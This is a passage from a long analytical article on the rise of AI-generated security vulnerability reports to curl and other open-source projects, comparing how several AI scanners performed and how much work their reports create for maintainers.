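The cookie file flaw would worry few people. The TFTP flaw can leak private data, but it is rated LOW mainly because a victim would have to reuse curl in a particular way with a hostile server, over a protocol that few people use. Stenberg complains that AI models now come up with "crazy sequences or option combinations" that do something unexpected but that nobody is likely to use.

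Not all the vulnerabilities found with AI are trivial. curl's table lists two vulnerabilities rated MEDIUM or above for 2025 and at least eight for 2026: two in January, four in June, one in September and the HIGH in October. That is at least a fourfold increase, but the total has grown faster, from at most 11 in 2025 to 69 by mid-October 2026, so the more serious flaws make up a smaller share.

Severity grades are hard to compare over longer periods. Of the 24 vulnerabilities published in 2016, the team graded 11 HIGH, 13 MEDIUM and none LOW. All but one of the first 72 entries in the table, up to November 2017, rank MEDIUM or higher. It seems unlikely that people found almost no minor flaws in 17 years. More probably, the team used to grade more severely or treated small problems as ordinary bugs. The fall in severity since 2016 is therefore probably due in part to a change in grading,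 though curl's code may also have become much safer.

### Who decides

Every figure for quality and severity depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the code. The curl team has a reason to be strict, because each CVE means more work. In October, Stenberg announced that he would "deny and decline more vulnerabilities harder" when they don't hurt any users or existing applications.

A project that rejected reports just to keep its count low would run into trouble, because reporters can appeal within the CVE programme and somebody else would then assign the number. curl considered dismissing all LOW reports but dropped the idea for this reason. Since curl began issuing its own CVE numbers, it has rejected hundreds of reports, and the only such appeal has been the dispute over the hostname with a leading dot. Perhaps most reporters accept curl's decision, or perhaps few want to go through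 a process that took MITRE more than four months.

Reporters aren't neutral judges either, because a serious vulnerability does more for their reputation than a bug. Stenberg says they almost never understate a problem, and that over the last few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of all submissions below HIGH. For example, Anthropic's analysis classed all 45 findings in its batch as vulnerabilities, one of them MEDIUM. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all LOW, and classed 36 as just bugs. Three of the other four weren't bugs, and the patch proposed for the fourth would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

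## What maintainers of other projects report

Stenberg also wrote in his LinkedIn post that maintainers of many other projects were telling him the same story. Several agreed with him in the replies, and Elektroniktidningen mentions the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js. glibc is the library of basic functions that most Linux programs rely on. Vim is a text editor popular with programmers, and Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on web servers. The article doesn't name the three maintainers or give figures from them, so their replies show little more than agreement. The Node.js project has published figures elsewhere, as have people at the Linux kernel and Python.

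### Node.js and related projects

Node.js takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne, as curl does. The Node.js security team wrote in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that low-quality reports had been increasing for years and had become more than it could handle over the holidays. The team received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts Node.js and other JavaScript projects, later described them as invalid.

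In its second-quarter update, the OpenJS Foundation (2026) counts 352 reports over the two years to the end of March 2026, or about 15 a month. It says reports jumped 4.6-fold in February, when AI agents that scan code arrived, and that 65 came in March alone. By March the team had closed its HackerOne page to people with no record of valid reports. Most of the March reporters had therefore presumably sent someone a valid report before, so beginners with chatbots can't explain the surge.

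Some of the reports were certainly right, because the June security release fixed at least twice as many vulnerabilities as usual. (The foundation gives the number as 18 in one place and 13 in another; six or seven used to be normal.)

Two of the foundation's other projects reject 70 to 90% of the reports they get: Express, a framework for building websites on Node.js, and Lodash, a collection of small helper functions. Their experience may differ less from curl's than this rate suggests, because the curl team also decides that about 85% of its reports aren't vulnerabilities, and roughly half of those rejected reports describe real bugs. The foundation calls its projects' rejected reports "invalid" without saying how many identified a real fault.

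The foundation published 49 CVEs across all its projects in the first half of 2026, up from three in the second half of 2025. The earlier count may be low partly because the foundation only started issuing its own CVE numbers in 2025.

### The Linux kernel

The most widely quoted figures come from Willy Tarreau. He leads development of HAProxy, which spreads web traffic over several servers, and helps handle reports to the security list of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Tom's Hardware traces the figures to comments he posted on LWN in March 2026. As Willison quotes him, the list received two or three reports a week "maybe two years ago", then probably ten a week over the last year, and five to ten a day since the start of 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

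Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week, at least a twelvefold increase in two years. Tarreau's figures are clearly estimates, though. He attributed the rise to ten a week entirely to AI slop, which implies seven or eight bad reports a week. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, who manages the kernel's stable releases and sits on its security team, had earlier estimated about one hallucinated report a week in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). Slop may have increased later that year, or Tarreau may have used the word more broadly.

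Tarreau also said that the list now received reports of the same bug from two different people every day, apparently because they had used similar tools. He said this had never happened before. In the LinkedIn thread, he agreed that one flaw could turn up several days in a row, and saw this as a reason to give up embargoes.

By May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The headline is misleading in his case, because he was complaining about "enormous duplication", not fabricated reports. Many reports also didn't belong on a private list. That month, Tarreau (2026) proposed a change to the kernel's instructions for reporters and wrote in *Documentation* that automated reports had left the security team with "way more messages than really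 needed".

In his slides for a talk to the finance industry, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, Kroah-Hartman agrees that the new reports are real. In another slide deck, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, he adds that the best models are "still wrong ¼ the time". In a description of that talk for a networking conference, he wrote that the kernel's networking code was "taking the brunt" of the flood.

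The kernel's CVE counts have risen too. Before the Kernel Recipes conference, Kroah-Hartman shared a graph of CVEs per kernel release. TechSpot (2026) puts the counts at about 500 per release from 6.9 to 6.19, around 1,000 from 7.0, and more than 1,500 at 7.2. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives higher figures for the same graph, roughly 1,200 at 7.0 and nearly 2,000 at 7.2. Either way, the number has at least tripled. When people asked if the new releases were worse, Kroah-Hartman joked that it was as if "some random tools got a bit better" at finding bugs. He added that the release in which developers had introduced the most CVEs was 5.15, from 2021.

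A kernel CVE often doesn't affect a particular machine. TechSpot notes that the vast majority are low-priority or concern obsolete drivers and old features. In the July email *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Greg KH (2026) estimated that only about 10% of the CVEs affect files that a normal system uses.

The number of CVEs is also a poor guide to the number of reports on the security list. Kroah-Hartman's slides show 100 CVEs a week for 2025, when by Tarreau's estimate the list was getting about ten reports a week. Most of the fixes behind those CVEs must have reached the kernel by another route. Daily CVE totals can also mislead. The 432 CVEs that prompted the July email came out almost at once because Kroah-Hartman had found time to clear his review queue after six weeks of conferences and holidays.

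### Python, Django and systemd

CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language, has unusually good records. hugovk (2026), in *Security*, counted the private reports the project received through GitHub: 18 in 2024 (starting in July), 41 in 2025, and 175 in roughly the first half of 2026, more than eight times the 2025 rate.

This increase is partly because the Python security team had fairly recently begun to steer reporters from email to GitHub. But email hasn't declined. hugovk's chart shows about 15 email discussions a month from 2023 to 2025 and as many as 50 in 2026. The two channels together had about 18 a month in 2025 and up to 80 in 2026, so the real rise is probably closer to fourfold. Some email discussions may not be vulnerability reports, and there were already about 40 email discussions a month in 2021 and 2022, before AI was a plausible cause.

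hugovk doesn't say what share of the reports was right, only that the team closes many as ordinary bugs and many others as neither bugs nor security problems. Python's CVEs have increased less than the reports. A chart by Seth Larson, who works full-time on Python's security, shows just over 20 in 2025 and a projected 65 or so for 2026.

Django is a framework for building websites in Python. In February 2026, after a release that fixed six vulnerabilities, its security team wrote that almost every report it received was now a variation on an earlier vulnerability (Django, 2026). People take a recent advisory and look for the same mistake in similar code. For example, in 2024 the team fixed a flaw that let an attacker work out which usernames exist on a site. One of the six new vulnerabilities was the same problem in a module that connects Django to the Apache web server.

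The team found such reports technically plausible but "only sometimes worth fixing". Its work had shifted from understanding new flaws to deciding how far its past decisions should extend. If it had once accepted a far-fetched scenario as a vulnerability, people could cite that decision to argue for every slightly more far-fetched one. It was considering whether to confirm fewer far-fetched scenarios as vulnerabilities, as curl has since done. Almost every day it also received duplicates of pending reports, or reports of vulnerabilities it had already fixed and announced.

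systemd, which starts and supervises programs on most Linux systems, has had a similar experience. In a March thread started by hanno (2026), a security specialist, one of its developers wrote that the quality of AI reports had "skyrocketed" late in 2025. He added that the models couldn't grasp a complicated security model, so they often reported real bugs that weren't security issues. hanno replied that humans have the same trouble, and that the line is partly a value judgement. People still argue over whether a harmless flaw counts if an attacker could combine it with other flaws.

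### Stenberg's Mastodon poll

Stenberg got the broadest response in April, when he asked his followers on the social network Mastodon if they saw the same trend in their own projects. In *High-Quality Chaos*, he lists 28 projects whose people said yes. They include large projects such as Firefox, git, Ruby, Wireshark and the Apache web server, but also Vikunja, a to-do list app. Two of the 28, curl itself and his employer's product wolfSSL, aren't quite independent of him.

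Stenberg's poll was, as he said, "unscientific". The respondents were followers of his who chose to reply, and because he had long complained about AI reports, maintainers with the same problem were more likely than others to be reading. He asked about a trend and didn't collect counts, so a project that went from one report a month to two could be listed beside the Linux kernel. His post lists only those who agreed and doesn't mention how many people said no. He suggested that the list was "just a random selection" of the projects that happened to see his question, which overstates how representative it was. In October, he reused the list in his slides under the heading "Everyone".

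The poll can't measure the trend, but the list is long enough to show that many unrelated projects see it. That answers one objection to AI's success, which is that a company with enough money and top security people can find bugs in any large program. hanno had been inclined to dismiss early news of AI-found flaws for that reason, and thought that one or two valid reports, or even Anthropic's work on Firefox, didn't prove much. He changed his mind when correct reports began to appear in projects everywhere.

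### Projects with a different experience

Some people were still complaining about bad reports long after Stenberg said they had gone. In May, according to Help Net Security, Jarom Brown of GitHub said its bounty team was inundated with submissions that showed no real security impact. They lacked a working demonstration, described attacks that proved unworkable when checked, or covered issues GitHub had already listed as ineligible. On 1 October, Google paused submissions of product vulnerabilities to its bounty for open-source software. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI's role in bug reports, cites press coverage that blamed the pause on a surge of AI spam.

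Both of these programmes are run by large companies that pay for reports, so they attract people who are after money, as curl's did until January. Brown's examples are also mostly unproven or trivial claims, and "spam" doesn't necessarily mean fabricated reports. Directus, a company with an open-source product for managing databases, says that when many people run similar tools on the same code, a single false positive can produce many detailed reports. Each is worded differently, so someone has to read them all to discover that they are duplicates.

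In March, Axios interviewed maintainers who were overwhelmed by AI-written reports short on details. It quoted Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, as saying that many people who submitted reports could no longer answer questions about the flaws they described. Infosecurity Magazine later reported his view that maintainers now face an influx of "genuinely relevant" findings rather than just slop.

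Smaller projects may not have seen a flood. Robinson estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. James Ranson maintains Trickster, a tool that speeds up monitoring dashboards by storing their data. His project evidently hadn't been a target yet when he told Axios, "We're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this."

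Other maintainers welcome the reports despite the work they create. At a conference in May, Torvalds called AI-found bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*. In a longer extract from his LWN comment, reposted as *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, Tarreau expects "a huge mess that might last for a few years", followed by much better software. He compares that outcome to the years before 2000, when programs shipped on discs and had to work because updates were hard to deliver.

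### How large the rise is elsewhere

*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that the third quarter of 2026 was the busiest in HackerOne's history, with 130% more reports across all its customers than a year earlier. The surge affected public programmes more than private ones, and those covering open-source code received even more reports, with more duplicates. Lee also says the share of useful reports is improving, although software now closes nearly half of all submissions as duplicates, spam or other clear-cut rejections. Lee works for HackerOne, which is a reason for caution about his account. His timeline labels January 2026 a "human-only" era, although curl had by then been getting chatbot reports through HackerOne for two years.

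This table compares HackerOne's growth with the projects that have published numbers:

| Where | Earlier rate | Later rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | one every 48 hours (2025) | one every 20 hours (April 2026) | 2.4 times |
| Linux kernel security list | about 10 a week (2025) | 5 to 10 a day (early 2026) | 3.5 to 7 times |
| Node.js | about 15 a month (two-year average) | 65 (March 2026) | 4.3 times |
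| CPython, GitHub and email | about 18 a month (2025) | up to 80 a month (first half of 2026) | up to 4 times |
| All HackerOne programmes | third quarter of 2025 | third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 times |

The figures cover different periods, and the Node.js average includes the busy months at its end, so the actual increase there was steeper than the figures show. Even so, curl's increase is one of the smaller ones, partly because reports to curl had already doubled in 2025.

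None of these rows describes a typical project. Projects that publish their numbers have probably had trouble with reports, and HackerOne's customers have all invited strangers to look for flaws. Data from GitHub, which hosts millions of projects, are more representative. Cyber Daily (2026) reports that vulnerability reports across GitHub quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days. The number of projects receiving reports more than doubled, so the average number of reports per receiving project less than doubled. Much of the increase was in reports to projects that had previously received none. These newcomers pull down the average, so projects that were already receiving reports may have seen a steeper rise. No project accounted for more than about 7% of the total.

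Research doesn't yet show how many vulnerability reports a typical project gets. *Copilot or Culprit?* examines 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and finds that reports of AI-found bugs receive less follow-up. Maintainers may be neglecting them, or the reports may leave fewer questions. The study covers bug reports in general, so it can't establish the number of vulnerability reports. A survey could ask maintainers directly. Linux Foundation Research and OpenSSF opened one in June, the *AI Security Survey* (2026), with questions about the risks AI has introduced and how prepared projects are. No results appear to have been published by early December.

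## What AI scans of curl's code found

Between August 2025 and December 2026, several AI systems searched curl's source code, and the same small team judged what they found. This allows a closer comparison of the scanners. The surge of reports across many projects doesn't show how good the scanners are, because projects differ in their code, their reporters and what they count as a vulnerability.

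### Autumn 2025: 809 possible faults

On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for unknown vulnerabilities, reported the curl flaw that became CVE-2025-9086. Three months earlier, Stenberg had complained that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help. He couldn't tell how much of the work on the Big Sleep report people had done, because the exchange "felt very human". Also in August, DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems had to find artificial vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including curl, without human help. In October, Stenberg was still waiting for a promised list of any real flaws the teams had found.

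Joshua Rogers, a security researcher the curl team had never dealt with, ran the first large scan. In mid-September he reported a fault in the code that let curl log in to FTP servers with Kerberos, an authentication system used mainly in large organisations. According to ZeroPath (2025), the company whose scanner Rogers used, the fault was a buffer overflow. It would have received a CVE number if the feature had not already been so broken that nobody could reach the faulty code. The team deleted the feature.

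Rogers then forwarded a list of more than 200 suspected faults, most of them found with ZeroPath. This surprised Stenberg, because the project already ran half a dozen other analysers and dealt with every warning they gave. He and Stefan Eissing worked through the list in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. Rogers immediately sent a second list of 47 items and a third of 158. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, who had reported a real vulnerability on 23 September, sent about 20 more suspected faults.

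The total had reached 809 by the time the team finished. Stenberg wrote in his letter of 17 October 2025 that the team had confirmed and fixed about 15% of these, which is roughly 120. About a quarter of the first list had led to a fix, so the share for the rest must have been only about 12%, and Stenberg already saw diminishing returns.

These percentages understate the scanners' accuracy. Few findings were complete false positives. Many of the findings that led to no fix described things that the maintainers considered too minor to change or didn't quite agree were wrong.

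ZeroPath's own count is higher. Four days after Stenberg's letter, the company wrote that its scanner had helped find and fix nearly 170 issues in curl. It listed 20 changes that Rogers had submitted himself and about 130 patches that the maintainers had made from the raw results, about 150 in total. Stenberg's figure of roughly 120 is more cautious, even though it also includes Aisle's findings. Part of the gap may come from counting patches instead of findings, since one finding can need several patches, and Rogers's 20 changes may never have been on the lists.

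Some of the faults could have harmed users but were hardly security problems. When curl resumed an interrupted upload over SFTP, an encrypted file-transfer protocol, it could truncate the file without reporting an error. In the login code, a comment described a line as removing a login method from the list of methods to try, but the line toggled the entry, so it added the method if it wasn't already on the list. Other faults were closer to vulnerabilities. If a mail server sent certain keywords in lower case, curl could fail to recognise them, and the connection might then proceed without encryption.

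ZeroPath overstates its case when it says no traditional scanner would ever have detected the faults it describes. Its examples include memory leaks, which older tools regularly catch when they can reach the code. Stenberg called the AI tools an evolutionary step. He thought their findings resembled what code analysers usually report, such as mixed-up variables, misread return codes and small leaks in odd situations.

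Very few of the 809 were vulnerabilities. Aisle (2026) counts five CVEs from its autumn work, and a separate Aisle post adds 24 code changes for a total of "29 valid findings". One of the five CVEs was in wcurl, the small companion tool. Aisle found two others after its scanner flagged a problem in curl's support for wolfSSH, a library for encrypted logins, and the company aimed the system at that code. Stenberg's October figures don't include the number of vulnerabilities that came from ZeroPath.

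### Codex Security and Mythos

OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, is the hardest to assess. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a tool that finds serious problems in large amounts of code with little noise, and reports critical issues in under 0.1% of the code changes it scanned across many projects. For curl, Stenberg gives only a combined estimate that Aisle, ZeroPath and Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026, and to "probably a dozen or more" CVEs. That estimate is not enough to calculate what share of Codex Security's reports were confirmed.

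Expectations were much higher for Mythos, which Anthropic had held back in April because it was supposedly too good at finding security flaws. Stenberg accepted an offer of access through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that supports open-source security, and signed a contract. Nothing happened for weeks, until someone who already had access offered to run the scan for him. Stenberg has not named that person. He didn't much mind the arrangement, since he had no time to experiment with prompts.

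The results arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines in the two folders that hold the command-line tool and the library. Several copies of the model had read files in parallel, and the main session had then checked each suspected flaw against the source. The system had also reviewed curl's past CVEs and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere.

The document listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" a little amusing, since only the AI itself had confirmed them. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged another to be just a bug. The other three were false positives that described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation. A separate list of about twenty ordinary bugs had hardly any false positives.

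Stenberg had expected a long list. He concluded that the hype around Mythos had so far been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. He allowed that it might be a little better than those tools and might be much better on other code. In the same post, he wrote that AI scanners in general were far better than traditional ones and that any project that hadn't used one would probably find a huge number of flaws by doing so.

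Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, notes that "countless people" defended Mythos against his verdict by repeating that curl is among the most scrutinised and tested code anywhere. The scan results opened with the same excuse, a warning that the most heavily used parts of curl were unlikely to contain anything.

This defence is only half right, because years of testing had removed the easy flaws but left many others. curl's *CVEs*, the project's table of published vulnerabilities, gives the first and last affected version for each one. All nine flaws listed for September 2026 were in curl before the May scan and remained until after the June release. The Mythos results listed HTTP/2, login methods and connection reuse among the areas covered, and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities (flaws in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't). Yet the nine flaws Mythos missed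 include two in which curl wrongly reuses a connection and two in which it uses memory after releasing it. One of the memory flaws was in the HTTP/2 code and dates from version 7.44.0, released in 2015.

### Aisle's claims and curl's records

Aisle, which sells its scanner to companies, has made the boldest claims about finding flaws in curl. Cohere, a developer of AI models, bought Aisle in November 2026. Aisle's posts about curl end with an invitation to buy, so its numbers need checking. Most of the numbers turn out to be right, but some of the comparisons based on them are misleading.

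In June, Aisle announced that it had found six of the 18 vulnerabilities in curl 8.21.0. The next most successful AI security company found three, and researchers using models from Anthropic and OpenAI found one each. Aisle's six are real vulnerabilities. In his release notes, Stenberg lists one of them, a mistake in which curl frees the same memory twice during login, as MEDIUM severity and the other five as LOW.

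Aisle also advertised one of the six as the oldest security issue ever reported in curl, and this claim is correct too. If an application changed the certificate or private key it used to identify itself, curl might keep using a connection opened with the old one. According to the project's table, the flaw dates from version 7.7 of March 2001, so it was over 25 years old when the team published it. The previous record, which curl had announced earlier in 2026, was 24.97 years.

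Another of the six is a LOW flaw that few applications are likely to trigger. According to curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an application has to set up dependencies between HTTP/2 transfers, reset the transfer, and then clean it up, at which point curl accesses memory it has already released. The options for setting up these dependencies are "extremely rarely used", and the mechanism is generally considered obsolete.

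The claim that got the most attention came in September, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). On 24 August, Stenberg had written on Mastodon that only three CVEs were pending for the next release, that Mythos "says it can't find any more", and that Codex Security showed an empty list. ZeroPath had nothing new either. Fort writes that Aisle then ran its own system. The next day Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Six of the 29 reports had become CVEs when curl 8.22.0 came out on 2 September.

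Fort argues that this was an unusually clean test and gives three good reasons: the rivals' empty results were public before Aisle's findings, no answer key existed for a model to memorise, and curl's maintainers decided what counted. curl's table lists all six CVEs with a grade of LOW, as Fort says. Three of the six reports went in on 24 August itself, which suggests that the scan was either very fast or already under way when Stenberg posted. The timing makes little difference, since the other tools had missed those flaws.

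"Found zero" is true only of the August round. Mythos had found a vulnerability in May, and Codex Security had contributed to earlier fixes. An empty list in Codex Security could also mean that the team had already dealt with everything on it. The six-to-zero result held for only thirteen days after Fort's post, until Anthropic reported the most serious curl flaw of the year.

It is less clear what happened to the other 23 reports. Aisle's customer page on curl describes one of the 29 as a false positive and the rest as valid, low-level bugs. But in his letter of 5 September 2026, Stenberg wrote that the team had paused its assessments before the release and still had an extensive queue, mostly from Aisle, which it already knew contained more vulnerabilities. So some of the 23 may have become CVEs in October. The confirmed rate was at least six in 29, or 21%, and possibly much higher.

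Stenberg then asked Aisle for a full audit. Aisle says that this produced 18 of the 24 CVEs in the October release, bringing its total to 35 in twelve months. That total consists of five from autumn 2025, six from June, six from September and 18 from October. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the same total and confirms that no other group or person has found as many. The 35 are about one in seven of all the vulnerabilities curl has published since 2000. The title of an Aisle post he links to credits the audit with 24 CVEs, 18 of them published that day. The other six are presumably those from September, though the title is easy to misread as claiming all 24 in the October release.

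Of the 30 Aisle CVEs published from June onwards, 29 are LOW and one is MEDIUM. None is HIGH.

The rest of Aisle's customer page is less reliable. It dates the Mythos scan to June instead of May and compares the scan's single CVE with Aisle's 17 before the audit, "the majority of which came after June". By Aisle's own dates, only six of the 17 came after June. The page is also comparing one scan with almost a year of work.

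The page also mentions 160 further bugs, describing them all as valid and fixed. The curl team received these in September as a separate list of faults that Aisle had found while looking for vulnerabilities. In his letter of 25 September 2026, Stenberg agreed that most were genuine and said the team was "cherry-picking" the ones it wanted to fix, with no deadline. The maintainers may since have fixed every bug they thought worth fixing, but that wouldn't mean they had accepted all 160.

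He has only praise for the collaboration. By late September, Rogers, who had joined Aisle, ranked fourth among contributors to curl's code in 2026, though he isn't on the security team that judges the reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied to Stenberg's August score that he was seeing the same thing in Linux: "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow..." Fort quotes this reply, which is useful evidence because Kroah-Hartman receives reports from all of these tools and has no product to sell.

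### The HIGH vulnerability and OSS Scanner

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported CVE-2026-92392, an HTTP/2 upload flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) writes that Tong found it with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that searches important open-source code for vulnerabilities. He called the report and its demonstration "awesome".

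The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) describes the HTTP/2 upload flaw as the first HIGH vulnerability in curl since October 2023. The curl team rated the other 23 flaws in the October release LOW. The article reported no known attacks that used the HTTP/2 flaw.

The flaw affects versions 8.12.0, released in February 2025, through 8.22.0, so every large scan described so far examined code that contained it. ZeroPath, Codex Security and Mythos didn't report it, and neither did Aisle in a year of work up to that September.

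This weakens Stenberg's May verdict in one respect. He had seen no evidence that Anthropic's technology found more advanced problems than other tools did. Four months later, an Anthropic researcher using Anthropic's scanner found a far more serious flaw in curl than any the other tools had found, and proved that an attacker could use it to run code. Finding a memory-handling fault is hard, and showing that an attacker could take control through it usually takes much more skill. Tong's report makes it difficult to maintain that the warnings about Anthropic's technology were mostly marketing.

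The May scan still missed this flaw, which was already in the HTTP/2 code when the scan reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. It is also uncertain whether Mythos deserves credit for the find. curl's records for October credit "Luna with Claude" for one flaw, presumably this one, but Claude is Anthropic's name for a family of models. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model OSS Scanner uses, and he could only presume that the company's AI was involved at all. It is unclear how much Tong did by hand, particularly in building the demonstration. This is also only one HIGH flaw, and the same scanner's next findings in curl were far less impressive.

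The HIGH flaw led to those findings. In his letter of 14 November 2026, Stenberg wrote that after Anthropic discovered the flaw, he thought it could be useful to join the OSS Scanner programme. Max Dymond of the security team applied in late October. Anthropic runs the scans periodically on its own computers and sends participating projects whatever it finds. The programme is modelled on OSS-Fuzz, a similar service for fuzzing.

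The first batch, emailed on 5 November, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five (11%) and classed 36 as just bugs. The other four were mistaken. The batch also included 23 findings that Anthropic had labelled ordinary bugs, which the team hadn't analysed by 18 November.

Of OSS Scanner's 45 claims, 41 (91%) pointed to real faults in the code. That is much better than the rate for typical vulnerability reports to curl in 2026, which was a little under 60%, and for the five claims from Mythos in May, three of which were false. OSS Scanner was very good at finding faults but bad at deciding which of them mattered. Stenberg similarly described the reports as high in quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

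Most of the faults were theoretical, in that no user had complained of them. Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. But he assumed that if curl hadn't joined, others with similar tools would have found the same faults and reported them one at a time. The team had not yet assessed the second batch when he wrote his letter of 5 December.

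### Why the scans are not a fair race

The table lists the scans in order. "Submitted" means what the company or researcher sent in, and a dash means there is no separate figure.

| Scan | Submitted | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, August 2025 | 1 vulnerability | 1 | – |
| ZeroPath and Aisle, autumn 2025 | 809 possible faults | 5 from Aisle, – for ZeroPath | about 120 faults fixed in all |
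| Codex Security, up to May 2026 | – | – | – |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 vulnerabilities, about 20 bugs | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 just a bug, 3 false positives |
| Aisle, June release | – | 6 | several ordinary bugs |
| Aisle, late August 2026 | 29 reports | 6 by 2 September (21%) | 1 false positive, according to Aisle |
| Luna Tong with OSS Scanner, September 2026 | 1 vulnerability | 1, rated HIGH | – |
| Aisle, October release | 160 bugs, – for vulnerabilities | 18 | most of the 160 accepted as bugs |
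| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities, 23 bugs | 5 of 45 (11%) | 36 just bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 wrong |
| OSS Scanner, December 2026 | 25 vulnerabilities | not yet judged | – |

The percentages are a poor basis for ranking the tools because they depend heavily on how the sender labels its findings. Aisle sent its 160 ordinary bugs separately and said they weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic labelled two thirds of its November findings as vulnerabilities, and most of those turned out to be ordinary bugs. The rates are closer together if every finding in each delivery is counted. Mythos had one vulnerability among about 25 findings (4%) and OSS Scanner had five among 68 (7%, before anyone had analysed the 23 bugs). Aisle's 18 October vulnerabilities and 160 bugs give 10% at most, because any vulnerability claims that curl's team rejected would lower the rate. Aisle still comes out ahead,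 but partly because skilled people sort its findings before curl's team gets them, which helps maintainers a lot but reveals little about the AI.

The order of the scans also matters, because ZeroPath and Aisle went first, in code that no AI scanner had searched thoroughly, and every later tool had to work with what they left. Stenberg made this point in Mythos's favour in May, when he wrote that the first tools had "many more and easier bugs to find". But the order can't explain why Aisle found more than ever from August to October, when it searched after everybody else. The cause could be a better system, more effort or both. Aisle says it had improved its product in late summer.

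The biggest unknown is how much effort went into the scans. Several Aisle engineers spent, in Stenberg's words, "a lot of time and energy" on curl over about a year, and they could follow up a promising lead, as they did with wolfSSH. The Mythos result of May came from one scan by one unnamed person. The project had evidently run Mythos again by August, but it isn't clear how often or with what instructions. Aisle claims that its system can beat the leading models "at a fraction of the cost". Testing that claim would require knowing how many hours and how much computing power each company had put into curl.

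The May post may have increased the effort spent looking for bugs in curl. Aisle says it set off a wave of research, though that probably exaggerates its effect, since reports were already arriving at twice the 2025 rate before the post. But once Stenberg had reported that Mythos found only one vulnerability, any competitor that found six could advertise the comparison, and Aisle did so at least four times.

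The competitors are also different kinds of tools. Mythos is a model, which somebody has to instruct. Aisle is a system that can run on different models and divides the work among several AI agents that look for flaws, check them and propose fixes. The company doesn't tie its results to any one model. Saying that Aisle beat Mythos therefore compares a specialised product with one person's use of a general model, and doesn't show that Aisle has a better underlying model. OSS Scanner may be Anthropic's answer to this, since it is also a specialised system.

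curl merges hundreds of fixes per release, so no two scans saw identical files, but most of the vulnerabilities were years old and in the code throughout, so these differences matter less than they might seem to. The judging changed more. The curl team applied a stricter standard for LOW severity by November than it had in May, which puts OSS Scanner at a disadvantage in the comparison. The team also knew who had sent each report and had worked closely with Aisle for a year. There is no sign that this biased its decisions, and anybody can check the published reports, but a proper experiment would have hidden the senders' names.

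A fair comparison would give every tool the same version of curl, the same budget and the same amount of human help, and would hide from the security team which tool produced each finding. The flaws published since would make a reasonable test set if the models had no access to reports about them. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison on curl, so the records support only a modest ranking. Aisle has found by far the most vulnerabilities in curl, nearly all of them minor, and Anthropic has found the worst one.

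## How much work a correct report takes

People on curl's security team have to work out whether each reported flaw is real, whether it matters and what to do about it, whichever tool found it. In his October slides, Stenberg called the AI reports "easy to generate" and "hard to process". He added that the better reports take more time.

### Why a correct report can cost more than a false one

A maintainer can close a fabricated report as soon as one essential claim proves false. The HTTP/3 report of May 2025 described a crash in a function that didn't exist, so nobody had to assess how bad the crash would have been. If the claim is true, the maintainer still has to do most of the steps that Stenberg lists in *The pressure*, from judging how important the flaw is to writing the advisory.

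A convincing false report can easily take longer to handle than a correct report of a trivial bug, though. In his letter of 27 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that some of that week's nine submissions had taken "a substantial amount of time to debunk". He gives no hours for either kind of report, so his remark about quality is an experienced maintainer's impression of the average.

AI also makes the reports longer. The longest that December week was 736 lines, and Stenberg thought 20 could have summarised it. A maintainer can't safely skim such a report, because the one condition that makes the flaw harmless could be anywhere in it. In a comment on *The pressure*, a reader who had worked on the Linux kernel's instructions for reporters said that AI-written reports list terrible consequences and bury them in four or five levels of conditions. The commenter added that maintainers find it hard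 to put these reports aside for later "because they try to scare you first".

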